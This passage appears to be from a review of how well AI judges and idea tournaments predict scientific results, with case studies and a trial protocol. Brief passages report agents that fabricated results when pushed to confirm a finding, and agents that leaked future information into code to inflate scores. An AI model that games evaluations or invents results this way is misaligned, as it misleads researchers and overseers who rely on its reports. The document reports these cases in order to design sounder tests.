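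These figures probably overstate how well the models would judge a tournament. In half of the cases, the researchers had asked for changes that would worsen the score, so the pool contained a wide range of outcomes. In a tournament, every idea is an attempt to improve something, so the differences will usually be smaller. The models also saw the finished code, and the three strongest predicted less well without it.

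A model's intent did not reliably predict whether its change would improve the score. When asked to improve the score, Fable 5.1 succeeded 88% of the time, GPT-6 Astra 62% and Kimi K3 52%. In one case, GPT-6 Astra proposed a stronger penalty on large weights in a program that identifies dog breeds, expecting the change to lower the score. Opus 5.5 also predicted a sizeable drop, but the score improved substantially.

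Accuracy varied between tasks. Opus 5.5's rankings explained 94% of the variation in results on one text task and 39% on the dog breeds task. Since each idea ran only once, some of the unexplained variation is luck in training, which no judge could predict.

### Chemistry, biology and medicine

Laboratory outcomes are harder to collect, but *Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) now provides a large test of current models. It contains 100 tasks built from papers published between January 2025 and August 2026, and 16 more from unpublished experiments. In a typical task, an agent is given 13 versions of a chemical reaction that differ in one additive and must rank them by yield. Agents had up to eight hours, a graphics processor and monitored web access. The researchers tested 13 combinations of model, effort setting and software.

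The typical ranking put 64% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Tournament ratings that accurate would have a correlation of about 0.43 with merit, and the top-rated of 100 ideas would be about 1.1 standard deviations above average in merit. The researchers chose most of the public tasks partly for their difficulty, measured mainly by GPT-6 Astra's trial scores, so the exact accuracy depends on that choice. They didn't use model scores to choose the private tasks, and 12 of the 13 combinations still ranked those better than chance.

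GPT-6 Astra's rankings were no better at its highest effort setting than at its medium one, though it typically took 4.8 times as long. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.52 with one another and 0.33 with the measurements, so a second or third judge will probably share many of the first one's mistakes.

Averages over a field can hide larger differences than those between fields. In one set of unpublished experiments, the agents ranked battery electrolytes by how well they conduct ions, and every correlation was between 0.89 and 0.95. When they ranked electrolytes from the same series by the range of voltages they can withstand, the correlations were between −0.55 and 0.07. Tu and colleagues found no clear overall difference between chemistry, materials science, biology and medicine.

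A tournament's judge usually reads a proposal for about a minute and has no simulation tools, so it works under poorer conditions than these agents. But the tasks involve comparing small variations within one experiment. Choosing between a root fungus and a disturbed plant clock is a different kind of problem, so the results may not carry over in either direction.

A judge model's confidence may not show which of its verdicts to trust. *SciPredict* (2026), a benchmark of 405 tasks in physics, biology and chemistry, found that models were right about 20% of the time however confident they were. Human experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on outcomes they considered unpredictable without an experiment to about 80% on those they considered predictable. If this holds for a tournament's judge, discarding its low-confidence verdicts won't improve the ranking, but an expert can usefully mark the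 pairs that need an experiment.

Bansal and colleagues cite a 2026 *Nature* paper by Ashokkumar and colleagues, which found that language models can predict the results of social science experiments but overestimate effect sizes. In the machine-learning experiments, by contrast, all five models underestimated large changes. A consistent error like this matters little for a ranking, which uses only the order, but it matters to anyone deciding whether the expected gain is worth the cost.

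### How the record distorts the test

#### Remembered results

A judge that has already seen a test pair's outcome can recall it instead of predicting it. Suppose a judge's accuracy on new pairs is 58%, but it can recall results for 30% of the test pairs and gets 95% of those right. Its measured accuracy will be 69%, so the designer will overestimate its accuracy on new ideas by 11 percentage points.

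The standard protection is to use outcomes published after the training data ends, but a paper's official date can be misleading if a preprint or talk came out a year earlier. A system with a search tool can also find the answer during the test. Wen and colleagues let their system retrieve only papers from before June 2024. Tu and colleagues removed identifying names, kept the measurements on a separate machine, screened the tools' output and told agents to stop if they came across the source.

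A language model that summarises a method from the finished paper may reveal the result by keeping a phrase such as "overcomes the instability of earlier methods". Mule and colleagues told their model to leave out results, then checked the test summaries by hand and removed or corrected those that still contained results.

#### Missing failures

Researchers publish successes more readily than failures. Suppose a field tries 100 ideas, of which 20 work, and publishes 16 successes and four failures. A judge that approved every idea would be right on 80% of the published ideas but only 20% of all the ideas tried.

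The problem remains when a judge compares ideas in pairs. When a paper introduces a method, that method usually beats an older one, so a judge can do well by recognising which method is newer. Wen and colleagues checked for this and found that their system was about as accurate when the older method had won as when the newer one had. But most of the models Mule and colleagues trained favoured newer ideas on the easiest pairs, and one often gave recency as its reason, although the descriptions contained no dates.

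An idea tournament ranks ideas proposed as new, and the most important ones to reject are plausible ideas that someone has already tried and quietly dropped. The published record contains few of these failures. Gottweis and colleagues list the lack of negative results as a limitation of Co-Scientist, because the system relies on the same literature. A judge trained on a record with so few failures may be too optimistic about a popular kind of idea, and a test drawn from the same record can't reveal this bias.

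### Running a sound retrospective test

A laboratory's own notebooks are often the best source of failures. The plant scientists, for example, could use their experiments from past seasons, most of which they never published.

1. Collect outcomes that the judge can't have seen, either unpublished or first made public after its training data ends. Include everything the laboratory tried in a given period, so that nobody picks the memorable cases.
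2. Write up each idea as it would have looked before the experiment, from the original plan where one exists. Use the same model and template as the real tournament, and have someone who knows the results check that the text doesn't give them away.
3. Pair ideas that answer the same question and that a tournament could plausibly have contained. Pairs of a new idea and an old baseline belong in a separate test.
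4. Run the full tournament as well as single matches, with the usual prompt, schedule and rating method. Restrict any search tool to material from before the experiments.
5. Judge each pair in both orders and give half credit when the verdict changes, so that guessing gives 50%. Report how often this happens.
6. Compare the result with simple rules, such as picking the longer write-up, the newer idea or the one closer to published work. If possible, ask experts who don't know the outcomes to judge the same pairs.
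7. Choose the prompt and the model on one set of outcomes and report accuracy on another. Wen and colleagues chose the best of ten prompts for their untrained models, and making such a choice on the test itself invites the optimizer's curse.
8. Report each field and each kind of measurement separately. Zhong and colleagues' judge, for instance, agreed with experts much less closely in biomedicine than in finance.

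Measurement error limits the accuracy a judge can reach. If two wheat treatments differ in yield by less than the variation between identical plots, the recorded winner is nearly random, and even a perfect judge would get many such pairs wrong. It helps to report accuracy both for all pairs and for only those with a clear difference.

The second is the number of outcomes. Distinguishing an accuracy of 60% from guessing takes about 200 independent pairs per field. Thirty finished experiments form 435 pairs, but they contain only 30 outcomes, and one lucky result affects 29 of the pairs. The margin of error should therefore come from resampling the experiments rather than the pairs. With 30 experiments, it will probably be wide enough to include the accuracy of both a useless judge and a good one, so a group with that few would do better to pool its records with laboratories that ask similar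 questions.

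## What happened when highly rated ideas were carried out

Carrying out new ideas avoids relying on results a model may have memorized or on records that leave out failures, but it is slow and expensive. Si and colleagues had researchers carry out ideas from their 2024 study, and ideas from Co-Scientist and Robin were tested on living cells.

### Forty-three research projects

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out 24 ideas by AI and 19 by human experts. Each participant named preferred topics and then received a random idea, without learning who had written it. Participants could change experimental details such as the datasets, but not the proposed method. They spent an average of about 100 hours each and handed in their code and a short paper. Then 58 reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews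 of the finished projects.

The ideas already had scores from human reviewers in the earlier study, so the researchers could compare scores before and after execution:

| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas before | AI ideas after | Human ideas before | Human ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
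| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. On effectiveness, the AI ideas fell by 1.88 points and the human ideas by 0.05. The average AI idea ended up between 3 and 5 on effectiveness. On the reviewers' form for finished projects, 3 means a method is mostly no better than existing ones, and 5 means mixed results. Neither group did well on the overall score, where 4 means rejection at a major conference.

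After execution, the human ideas scored higher than the AI ideas on every measure, but none of the differences is statistically significant when each idea counts once. When each review counts separately, the differences are significant on every measure except novelty. That analysis overstates the evidence because it treats four reviews of one project as four independent projects.

The AI ideas' effectiveness scores fell 1.83 points more than the human ideas' scores after execution. The AI ideas led by 1.17 points before execution and trailed by 0.66 afterwards, so nearly two-thirds of that difference comes from their higher starting scores. The study is good evidence that their early lead was unjustified, but much weaker evidence that they were worse than the human ideas.

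The optimizer's curse probably explains little of the drop, because the researchers assigned ideas at random rather than picking the highest-scoring ones. Lucky and unlucky scores should roughly cancel out, so the first reviewers probably overrated the AI ideas as a group.

#### Scores before and after

For anyone who ranks ideas, the more important result is how well the early scores predicted the later ones within each group. Si and colleagues report these correlations in an appendix:

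| Correlation between scores before and after | AI ideas | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −0.02 | −0.08 |
| Excitement | −0.32 | 0.21 |
| Effectiveness | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Overall | −0.09 | 0.16 |

The correlation for excitement was −0.32, which would mean that AI proposals rated more exciting tended to become less exciting projects. With 24 ideas, though, the 95% interval runs from about −0.64 to 0.09, so there may be no relationship.

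Combining the two groups gives a correlation of about 0.02 for the overall score, with an interval from −0.30 to 0.33. The upper end corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of 61% under the earlier conversion. The early scores were therefore very unlikely to be more than modestly informative, and they may have been useless.

The true relationship is probably somewhat stronger than these figures suggest. Both sets of scores are averages of a few reviews, and random disagreement between reviewers weakens any correlation. The AI ideas also came from the top of the Stanford ranking or from the first author's selection, so the weakest ideas were already excluded. Including them would have made the differences in quality larger and easier to predict.

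The early scores came from human reviewers judging ideas that hadn't been carried out, so the study bears only indirectly on tournaments. The correlations don't use the tournament's points, and a model judge might predict outcomes better or worse than these reviewers did. But designers usually check a judge by its agreement with experts, and if the experts' scores hardly predict outcomes, a judge that reproduced those scores perfectly would predict outcomes just as poorly.

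#### Why the AI ideas fell further

Changes to the plans explain a small part of the drop. Participants made about three changes per project for both AI and human ideas, mostly to datasets, models, prompts and metrics. The clearest difference was that participants replaced the planned human evaluation with automatic evaluation for six AI ideas, to save time and money. None of the human ideas needed this change.

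One of the six ideas proposed having native speakers and cultural experts rate a model's answers. A reviewer of the proposal had singled out this plan as a possible major contribution, and a reviewer of the finished project criticised its absence. A proposal can promise an expensive study without anyone having to run it, so a judge that rewards ambitious plans will reward such promises. But when Si and colleagues excluded all six ideas, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores.

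Other plans depended on data that the participants couldn't use. One participant reported that a proposed dataset didn't exist. In another case, two datasets lacked the speaker information the experiment needed. A judge with a search tool could catch some of these problems before an idea wins a match.

Si and colleagues put more weight on what reviewers considered at each stage. Before execution, reviewers often assumed that the method would work and scored the idea accordingly. After execution, nearly all reviewers discussed the results, which showed, for example, that one AI method for more empathetic answers was hardly better than asking the model for empathy. They also noticed missing comparisons, weak metrics and high computing costs, which the first reviewers had rarely mentioned.

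This explains why scores fall, but not why they fell further for the AI ideas, since reviewers treated both groups alike. Perhaps the AI proposals contained bigger promises than the human ones, and reviewers who assumed success gave them credit for those promises, but the study didn't test this.

#### How far the result reaches

All the ideas were new ways of prompting language models, chosen because one person could test them in three months. Results may differ for ideas that need large datasets or laboratory work. The AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and current models write better ones, so the size of the drop is out of date. Human reviewers' difficulty in predicting results is less likely to have changed.

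Only one person carried out each idea, so a disappointing result may reflect that person's work rather than the idea. People assigned human ideas spent 113 hours on average, and those assigned AI ideas spent 94. The extra effort may have helped the human ideas, or the AI ideas may have needed less work. Reviewers gave both groups nearly identical marks for code quality and for how closely the projects followed the original plans, so a large difference in execution is unlikely.

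Of the 66 people who began, 23 didn't finish. Si and colleagues attribute one of these cases to a vague idea and the others to personal reasons. The failure of the vague idea is also an outcome, because a laboratory that had picked it would have wasted its time, but the averages don't include it.

### Co-Scientist's drugs for leukaemia and liver disease

Laboratory tests depend less on opinion than reviews do, although researchers still decide what counts as success. In Co-Scientist's first leukaemia test, the oncologists chose five drugs from the top 30. Binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin inhibited leukaemia cells, while pravastatin and dimethyl fumarate had little or no effect. Cerivastatin and pravastatin are both statins and block the same enzyme, so a plausible mechanism alone was not enough to identify the drug that worked.

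Binimetinib had the most impressive result. It halved the growth of some leukaemia cells at 2 nanomolar, while halving the growth of non-leukaemia control cells took a much higher concentration. But Gottweis and colleagues report that an earlier trial had already given binimetinib to patients with relapsed leukaemia, with limited success. Co-Scientist proposed using it instead as part of a first treatment, but in a later analysis suggested it for frail patients who had already had many treatments. Those patients sound much like the ones in the earlier trial. The cell experiment can't show whether either plan would help patients.

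#### Candidates without earlier evidence

The second test was harder. The system had to propose drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia, and it received no expert feedback along the way. Experts picked three candidates, and one of them, KIRA6, inhibited the cells. The concentration needed to halve growth varied widely between cell lines:

| Cells | Concentration of KIRA6 that halved growth |
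|---|---|
| KG-1a leukaemia | 10 nanomolar |
| NOMO-1 leukaemia | 144 nanomolar |
| TK6, non-leukaemia control | 180 nanomolar |
| HL-60 leukaemia | 870 nanomolar |
| MOLM-13 leukaemia | 1,750 nanomolar |

A useful drug should harm leukaemia cells at a lower dose than other cells. KIRA6 did this clearly in one leukaemia cell line and barely in a second. In the other two, stopping the leukaemia cells took a higher dose than stopping the control cells. Gottweis and colleagues emphasise the 18-fold difference between KG-1a and the controls, which may point to a treatment for one kind of leukaemia. Someone who had tested only MOLM-13 would probably have concluded that KIRA6 had failed.

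The results shown for the two failed candidates, nanvuranlat and leflunomide, come from MOLM-13 cells, the line least sensitive to KIRA6. Other leukaemia cells might have responded to them, so the success rate of one in three depends on the choice of cells as well as on the ideas.

The idea of using KIRA6 was also only partly new. Researchers studying this leukaemia had already looked at the protein that KIRA6 blocks, though not with this drug. Co-Scientist noted this in its own review and rated the idea moderately novel.

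#### Liver fibrosis

For liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue, Co-Scientist proposed targeting proteins that control how genes are switched on and off, and suggested drugs that act on them. Experts selected three of the top-ranked targets, and drugs against two of them reduced fibrosis in organoids, small pieces of liver-like tissue grown from human cells, without poisoning the tissue. One of these drugs, vorinostat, is already approved to treat one type of cancer, which would make a clinical trial easier to start.

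#### Drug combinations

Co-Scientist also proposed seven drug combinations for leukaemia, five pairs and two triples. The tests measured whether the drugs were synergistic, meaning that together they did more than their separate effects would predict. Most results in MOLM-13 cells were synergistic. In KG-1a cells, some combinations were synergistic and others were antagonistic, meaning the drugs partly cancelled each other out. Palbociclib with selinexor was among the combinations that worked in both cell lines.

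The charts of the three-drug results probably look too favourable. Each experiment varied the doses of all three drugs, but a flat chart has room for only two, so the researchers showed the strongest positive interaction found at any dose of the third. Picking the highest of several noisy measurements tends to overstate the true effect, a problem known as the optimizer's curse.

### The hypothesis that matched an unpublished finding

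In Co-Scientist's best-known success, its top-ranked hypothesis matched the microbiologists' finding about mobile pieces of DNA and the tails of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. The match involved no new experiment. José Penadés, who co-led the laboratory work, said in Imperial College London's *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* that the group had chosen a question it had already explored.

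*AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (2025) describes the comparison. The question had taken years of experiments to settle. The microbiologists assessed the five highest-ranked hypotheses, and some of the others led to new lines of research in their laboratories.

This is better evidence for the ranking than the drug tests are, because the top-ranked hypothesis was the one that experiments had confirmed. Its strength depends on how many hypotheses in the pool involved phage tails. A random pick would have had an even chance of success if half of them did, but only a 1-in-50 chance if one in 50 did.

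The match is also less surprising if much of the answer was already in print. The mobile pieces of DNA belong to a family called phage-inducible chromosomal islands, or PICIs. *Hijacking the Hijackers* (2019) describes how PICIs travel in particles built from phage proteins and often move between genera, which are groups of related species. According to *Phage-mediated horizontal gene transfer and its implications for the human gut microbiome* (2022), they also use several phages as helpers. Someone who combined these facts might well guess that PICIs reach new hosts by borrowing parts from different phages.

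In the system's favour, both accounts concern PICIs in general, while the new finding was about a kind that makes its own protein shell and takes tails from a variety of phages. The system apparently had most of the information it needed but still had to connect it, which is useful work. But a hypothesis close to published results is easier for a judge to recognise as plausible, so this success doesn't show how a correct idea with little support in the literature would rank.

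### Robin's drugs for blindness

In Robin's first round, the analysis agent found that Y-27632, one of the top-ranked drug candidates, helped the eye cells clear debris. Y-27632 blocks an enzyme called ROCK.

This result confirmed an idea that already had support, since Robin had found a paper showing that Y-27632 had the same effect in human eye cells that were poor at clearing debris. Robin then suggested measuring gene activity in the treated cells, and the experiment showed a threefold rise in ABCA1, a gene for a pump that removes fats from cells. A drug might be able to target that pump directly.

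The best of the ten drugs in the second round was ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma. FutureHouse regards the proposal to use ROCK inhibitors for the dry form of macular degeneration as new, although others had suggested them for the wet form. Some people called the idea obvious in retrospect. Andrew White, one of Robin's developers, told *The Scientist* ("An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness") that he took this as a sign that people found it believable. The team also said the idea was not a bold leap like those AI has made in the game of Go.

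#### How many drugs, and how large an effect?

It is unclear how many drugs FutureHouse tested in the first round, so the success rate could be one in five or one in ten. The preprint gives five drugs, but *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) gives ten. Ten may be correct, because the preprint's methods list 21 compounds. One first-round candidate was a pair of compounds, so two rounds of ten candidates would account for all 21, while rounds of five and ten would account for only 16.

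The size of ripasudil's effect is also in doubt. Robin's agent calculated that the drug multiplied debris clearing by 7.5, while a human analysis found a factor of 1.75. The preprint reports both figures but doesn't explain the gap. It describes the two analyses as similar, except that the human one also removed background signal, which it calls minimal. Removing that signal is therefore unlikely to explain a fourfold difference.

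Both analyses found that ripasudil worked, so the list contained an active drug. But an unreliable effect size is a serious problem when a system feeds its results back to the generator, because the next proposals may build on an exaggerated success. A group that uses such an agent should have a person independently analyse at least the winning results.

Ripasudil's lead over Y-27632 doesn't clearly show that the second list was better than the first. The researchers tested each drug at the highest concentration proposed in the literature, which was 100 micromolar for ripasudil and 20 micromolar for Y-27632. They acknowledge that a firm comparison would need other doses and longer treatment.

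Rodriques and colleagues said in a May 2026 update that the *Nature* version includes validation in primary human retinal stem cells. It also describes KL001, an experimental drug that may improve clearing by changing the cells' daily rhythm. FutureHouse knows of no earlier proposal of this mechanism, so KL001 answers the complaint that Robin's ideas are obvious better than ripasudil does. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) described the hypotheses from both Robin and Co-Scientist as largely straightforward proposals that a certain drug will work for a certain disease. None of the proposed treatments for eye disease has yet gone through the preclinical tests and clinical trials that Nature Asia lists as necessary.

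### The missing comparison

These experiments show that idea tournaments can produce lists containing ideas that work, at least in vitro, so a laboratory looking for candidates has good reason to read such a list. The experiments provide much less evidence about whether the ranking helped to find the working ideas.

The numbers are small, to begin with. If three of five drugs work, the 95% interval for the underlying success rate runs from about 15% to 95%:

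| Co-Scientist's test | Tested | Worked | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First leukaemia drugs | 5 | 3 | 15% to 95% |
| Leukaemia drugs without earlier evidence | 3 | 1 | 1% to 91% |
| Liver fibrosis targets | 3 | 2 | 9% to 99% |

Even these intervals are optimistic, because they treat the results as independent, and two statins are more alike than two drugs picked at random.

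A success rate also means little without a base rate, the share of comparable drugs that would have passed the same test. Suppose that, of the drugs an oncologist might plausibly suggest, only 10% inhibit leukaemia cells under these conditions. Three or more successes in five would then happen by chance less than 1% of the time. If half of them did, it would happen 50% of the time. Nobody measured the base rate, but it could be substantial because many drugs harm cells in a dish if the dose is high enough.

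Experts also made the final choice in all three of these tests. The oncologists preferred drugs that act on several processes involved in relapse and resistance. Their knowledge may explain some of the successes, and they might have done just as well with 30 unranked suggestions.

Three successes in five are compatible with a good generator, good experts and a judge that contributed nothing. Suppose, as an invented example, that a generator proposes 200 drugs, half of which would work in a dish. A judge that ranked them at random would put about 15 working drugs in the top 30. Experts who picked five of those 30 at random would typically get two or three successes, and experts with some skill would get more.

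Robin's first round avoids one of these problems, because the researchers took their candidates straight from the top of the ranking. But they didn't test drugs from the bottom for comparison. If most low-ranked drugs had also improved debris clearing, the tournament would have added little. The Stanford study compares AI ideas with human ones, but its AI ideas also all came from the top of the pool, so it can't show whether the rest would have done worse.

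When tests require few resources, researchers can test every idea, including those expected to fail, as Bansal and colleagues did. A laboratory that can run only five experiments will be reluctant to use two of them on ideas near the bottom of its list, even though it would learn more about the ranking from those two than from two more at the top.

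## Designing an experiment that tests the ranking itself

To find out whether its ranking helps, a laboratory has to test some ideas that the ranking would not have selected. None of the published laboratory studies did this. The laboratory would compare the top-ranked ideas with a random draw from the same pool, much as a clinical trial compares a drug with a placebo.

### The protocol

1. Fix the pool. Write up every idea in the same template, settle unclear details, and group near-duplicates so that six versions of one explanation count once.
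2. Freeze the ranking. Save the ratings, match results, prompt and model version in a dated file that nobody can change.
3. Define success before any test. For a list of leukaemia drugs, it might mean halving the growth of at least two of four named cell lines below a stated dose. Write down the main comparison, the number of ideas and the rule for unfinished tests as well.
4. Draw the ideas. Take the top ten, for example, and let a random number generator pick ten of the others.
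5. Replace the names with code numbers and shuffle them. Someone who takes no part in the tests keeps the key.
6. Carry out the ideas in random order, with the same budget for each. Whoever does the work may change practical details but not the idea, and logs every change.
7. Have the results assessed by people who don't know the ratings.
8. Open the key and report every idea drawn, including those that failed for practical reasons.

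The comparison group should come from all the remaining ideas, not just the lowest-ranked ones. If the top-ranked ideas beat the ten lowest-ranked, that would show only that the judge can recognise bad ideas.

Freezing the ranking needn't delay the experiment. In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) fixed their selection rules 73 seconds before the final evaluation began. Reporting every idea also matters, because omissions can inflate the success rate. If four of ten top-rated ideas work and the laboratory quietly drops three impractical ones, its reported success rate rises from 40% to 57%.

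People may try harder with an idea they know ranked first, so the ratings must be hidden from them, and from software agents too. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) reports that when prompts pushed two agents to confirm a published result, both abandoned their correct conclusion that an analysis could not be completed. They made up plausible results instead, filling the gaps with numbers from the paper. An agent that carries out an idea should therefore receive the method, but not the rating or the proposal's predicted result.

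### Rival rankings

Beating a random draw is a low bar, so the trial should include cheaper ways of ranking the same frozen pool:

- an expert's choice
- word count alone
- a single score for each idea, without matches
- a model trained on past outcomes
- the probability scoring that Rajwal and colleagues tested.

The laboratory can skip the matches if single scores pick ideas as good as the tournament's. If ranking by word count works equally well, the judge is probably adding nothing.

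Every ranking is compared with the same random group, and an idea on several lists needs only one test. But ideas that two rankings share can't show which ranking is better. If the tournament and the single scores agree on seven of their top ten, the comparison depends on three ideas from each list and will take many pools to settle. Six rankings, including the tournament, allow 15 pairwise comparisons, and one of these may well look significant by luck, so the plan should name the main comparison in advance.

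Many laboratories let experts choose from a shortlist, as the oncologists did with Co-Scientist's drugs. The trial can copy this by giving experts two unlabelled lists, the 30 top-ranked ideas and 30 chosen at random, and asking them to pick five from each. Any difference in success between the two sets of picks then shows what the ranking adds to the experts' own judgement.

### How many ideas to test

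Suppose 30% of top-rated ideas work, compared with 15% of random ones. The usual formula for the number of ideas in each group is:

n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.30, p₂ is 0.15 and p is their average, 0.225. The value 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so a useless ranking would appear to make a difference one time in 20. The value 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the trial would detect a real difference of this size four times in five. The result is 121 ideas per group, or 242 tests.

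| Success among top-rated ideas | Success among random ideas | Ideas needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 906 |
| 30% | 15% | 121 |
| 40% | 15% | 49 |
| 50% | 15% | 27 |

The second row is a realistic target. In the normal model used earlier, if 15% of all ideas work and ratings correlate with merit at 0.3, about 30% of the top tenth will work. Getting 121 ideas in the top tenth requires about 1,210 ideas, for example 12 pools of 100. Several pools are also better than one because a judge may do well on one research goal by luck.

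Recording how well each idea worked, rather than whether it passed a threshold, roughly halves the number of ideas needed. If outcomes follow a bell curve, the gap between pass rates of 30% and 15% corresponds to half a standard deviation, which takes about 60 ideas per group to detect. Another option is to draw ideas from the whole ranking and correlate their ratings with their outcomes, which takes about 85 ideas in total if the true correlation is 0.3. Comparing the top tenth with the bottom tenth would take only about 15 ideas per group, but it would test whether the ranking can reject bad ideas, which is an easier task.

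It also helps to pair a top-rated idea with a random one for the same research goal and have the same person carry out both, because the two projects then differ in fewer irrelevant ways. Si and colleagues got the clearest result of their 43-project study in a similar way, by comparing each idea's scores before and after execution.

A trial with ten ideas per group can still detect a very large effect or rule out an extravagant claim. For example, if all ten top-rated ideas fail, the true success rate is unlikely to be above 31%. The trial's results can also be combined with those of other laboratories that used the same protocol and definition of success.

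### Weighting the results

Suppose a laboratory has 100 ideas and tests the top-ranked ten, plus ten chosen at random from the other 90. Four of the top ten work, as do two of the random ten.

Adding these up gives six successes in 20 tests, or 30%. That overestimates the pool's success rate, because half of the tested ideas came from its top tenth. Each random idea stands for nine of the 90, so its result should count nine times. The pool therefore has an estimated 4 + 9 × 2 = 22 working ideas, a base rate of 22%. The top group's success rate of 40% is about 1.8 times the base rate.

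This estimate is very uncertain. Two successes in a random ten are compatible with anywhere from 3 to 48 working ideas among the 90, so the base rate could be between 7% and 52%, and the top ten could have done anywhere from 0.8 to 5.7 times as well as the pool. All of this uncertainty comes from the random group, so if the laboratory can run more tests on this pool, it should use them to enlarge that group.

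The same method works for more complicated draws if the laboratory records each idea's chance of selection. The weight is one divided by that chance. An idea with a 2% chance would count 50 times, so very small chances make the estimate unstable.

### Where such trials are affordable

In the study of 43 projects, Si and colleagues paid participants $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, and reviewers $50 a review. At those rates, with about 103 hours of work and four reviews per project, 242 projects would cost around $690,000, not counting computing.

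Coding agents greatly reduce the work of testing ideas in machine learning. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a plain-language idea into a test result. A language model writes ten versions of the code change in parallel and gets up to two attempts to repair each one that doesn't fit the existing program. The first version that fits goes to a scheduler, which finds free processors and runs the experiment. One of the two research problems was to train a small language model as well as possible in 25 minutes on eight graphics processors. At that rate, 242 ideas would take about 800 processor-hours. The researchers used the system to search for better methods, but it could also run every idea in a frozen ranking.

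High-throughput assays can also test many drugs at once. A standard 384-well plate holds 100 drugs in triplicate and leaves 84 wells for controls. A laboratory with a suitable assay can then test the whole pool, without sampling or weights, and compare any number of rankings against the same results. Robots have done this kind of work for years. One of them, Eve, combined automated drug screening with software that chose what to test next. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) calls Eve the forerunner of today's self-driving laboratories.

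Checking an idea takes almost no time or money in some computational fields. In *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, Yang and Shi (2026) had models propose claims about how design choices interact in two machine-learning benchmarks. Published tables contain every result, so a program could check each claim exactly. The researchers also had a panel of other models estimate how likely each claim was, and measured how much more often the claims held than those estimates predicted. A true claim therefore scored higher if the panel had rated it unlikely.

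For claims from Claude Sonnet on one benchmark, their selection step raised this measure in every preregistered test. In later checks it also beat random selection from the same pools, a comparison the drug studies lack. But when they tuned the system to score higher with a model judge, its scores rose while the share of true claims fell sharply for every generator, a drop they would have missed without the tables.

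*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics, where checking a candidate solution costs almost nothing, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. A ranking tested in fields where ideas are cheap to check may not work as well in fields where testing is expensive, which is where laboratories need it most.

### Does the code test the idea?

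The result of an automated trial depends on the agent that carries out the idea as well as on the idea itself. Claude 4.5 Sonnet got valid results from 84% of its own ideas for improving a training algorithm, while GPT-5 got them from 42% of the same ideas. If the trial counts ideas without a valid result as failures, changing the agent alone could halve the success rate.

This probably affects ambitious ideas more than others. In a separate experiment, Si and colleagues found that ideas with longer reasoning behind them ran successfully less often, and they suspect these ideas were more complex. A ranking that favours ambitious ideas could therefore look worse than it is. A trial should report results for all the ideas drawn and, separately, for those the agent implemented faithfully.

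A program written to test an idea may run and still test a different one. *IdeaAMBIG* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collected 163 real cases in which a description of a method left out something essential or stated it vaguely. The best of 13 models found only 9.6% of these gaps unaided. Supplying the missing information raised the share of descriptions ready to implement from 14% to 98%. People should therefore check every idea for gaps, with equal care, before the ranking is final. Clarifying only the leading ideas would give them an unfair advantage in the tests.

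Programs that faithfully implement the same idea can still differ in accuracy. Ning and colleagues had agents write many independent programs for the same written ideas, in 3,048 attempts on 31 classification tasks. In their main follow-up, the accuracy of faithful programs for one idea typically varied by about one percentage point. With a simple agent, reusing the code of the program with the best early score beat the baseline by an average of 0.48 points, while writing new programs for the selected ideas beat it by only 0.10. With a more autonomous agent, the gains were 0.80 and 0.35. A few tasks account for much of the difference between reusing code and writing new programs, and on the typical task it was only about 0.03 points. Still, a good score for one program is better evidence for reusing that program than for the idea behind it.

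To compare two groups of ideas, it is usually a better use of money to write one program for each of many ideas than many programs for each of a few, because lucky and unlucky programs average out within a group. But before building on any one idea, a laboratory should have it implemented again from scratch.

Agents can also raise a score without improving anything. While developing their system, Si and colleagues repeatedly saw agents change the code so that information about future words leaked into the model's predictions. They then froze the evaluation settings and made the model predict one word at a time. For their other problem, they kept the scoring code in a separate file that the agent could not open.

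### Slow results and importance

The wheat group needs a season to test an idea, and breeders may need ten years to use it. The plan can set several checkpoints, such as one season and three years, and compare all ideas at the same age. An early measurement, such as how far the leaf pores open, can stand in for yield only if later results show that the two are related.

By the time results from slow experiments arrive, the judge will be out of date. The frozen pool will still be useful because newer judges can rank it, as long as the results are unpublished and nobody has used them to tune a judge. This requires good records, and Zitnik suggests that AI track which hypothesis led to which result while scientists choose the experiments.

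Assays don't measure how important an idea is, and a judge can achieve a high success rate by picking safe ideas. A judge using Robin's drug prompt, which puts existing evidence first, might do this. Before the tests begin, experts who don't know the ratings can score how new each idea is and how much it would matter if it worked.

Suppose two of ten top-rated ideas work and each scores 8 for importance, while four of ten random ideas work and each scores 3. The random group has twice as many successes, but the top group has more total importance, at 16 to 12. Which group did better depends on whether one success with a score of 8 is really worth more than two with a score of 3. The report should therefore give both figures so that readers can weigh them by their own priorities. Total importance can also depend on one or two ideas, so measuring it requires a larger trial than measuring the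 success rate.

### Reserving a share for random ideas

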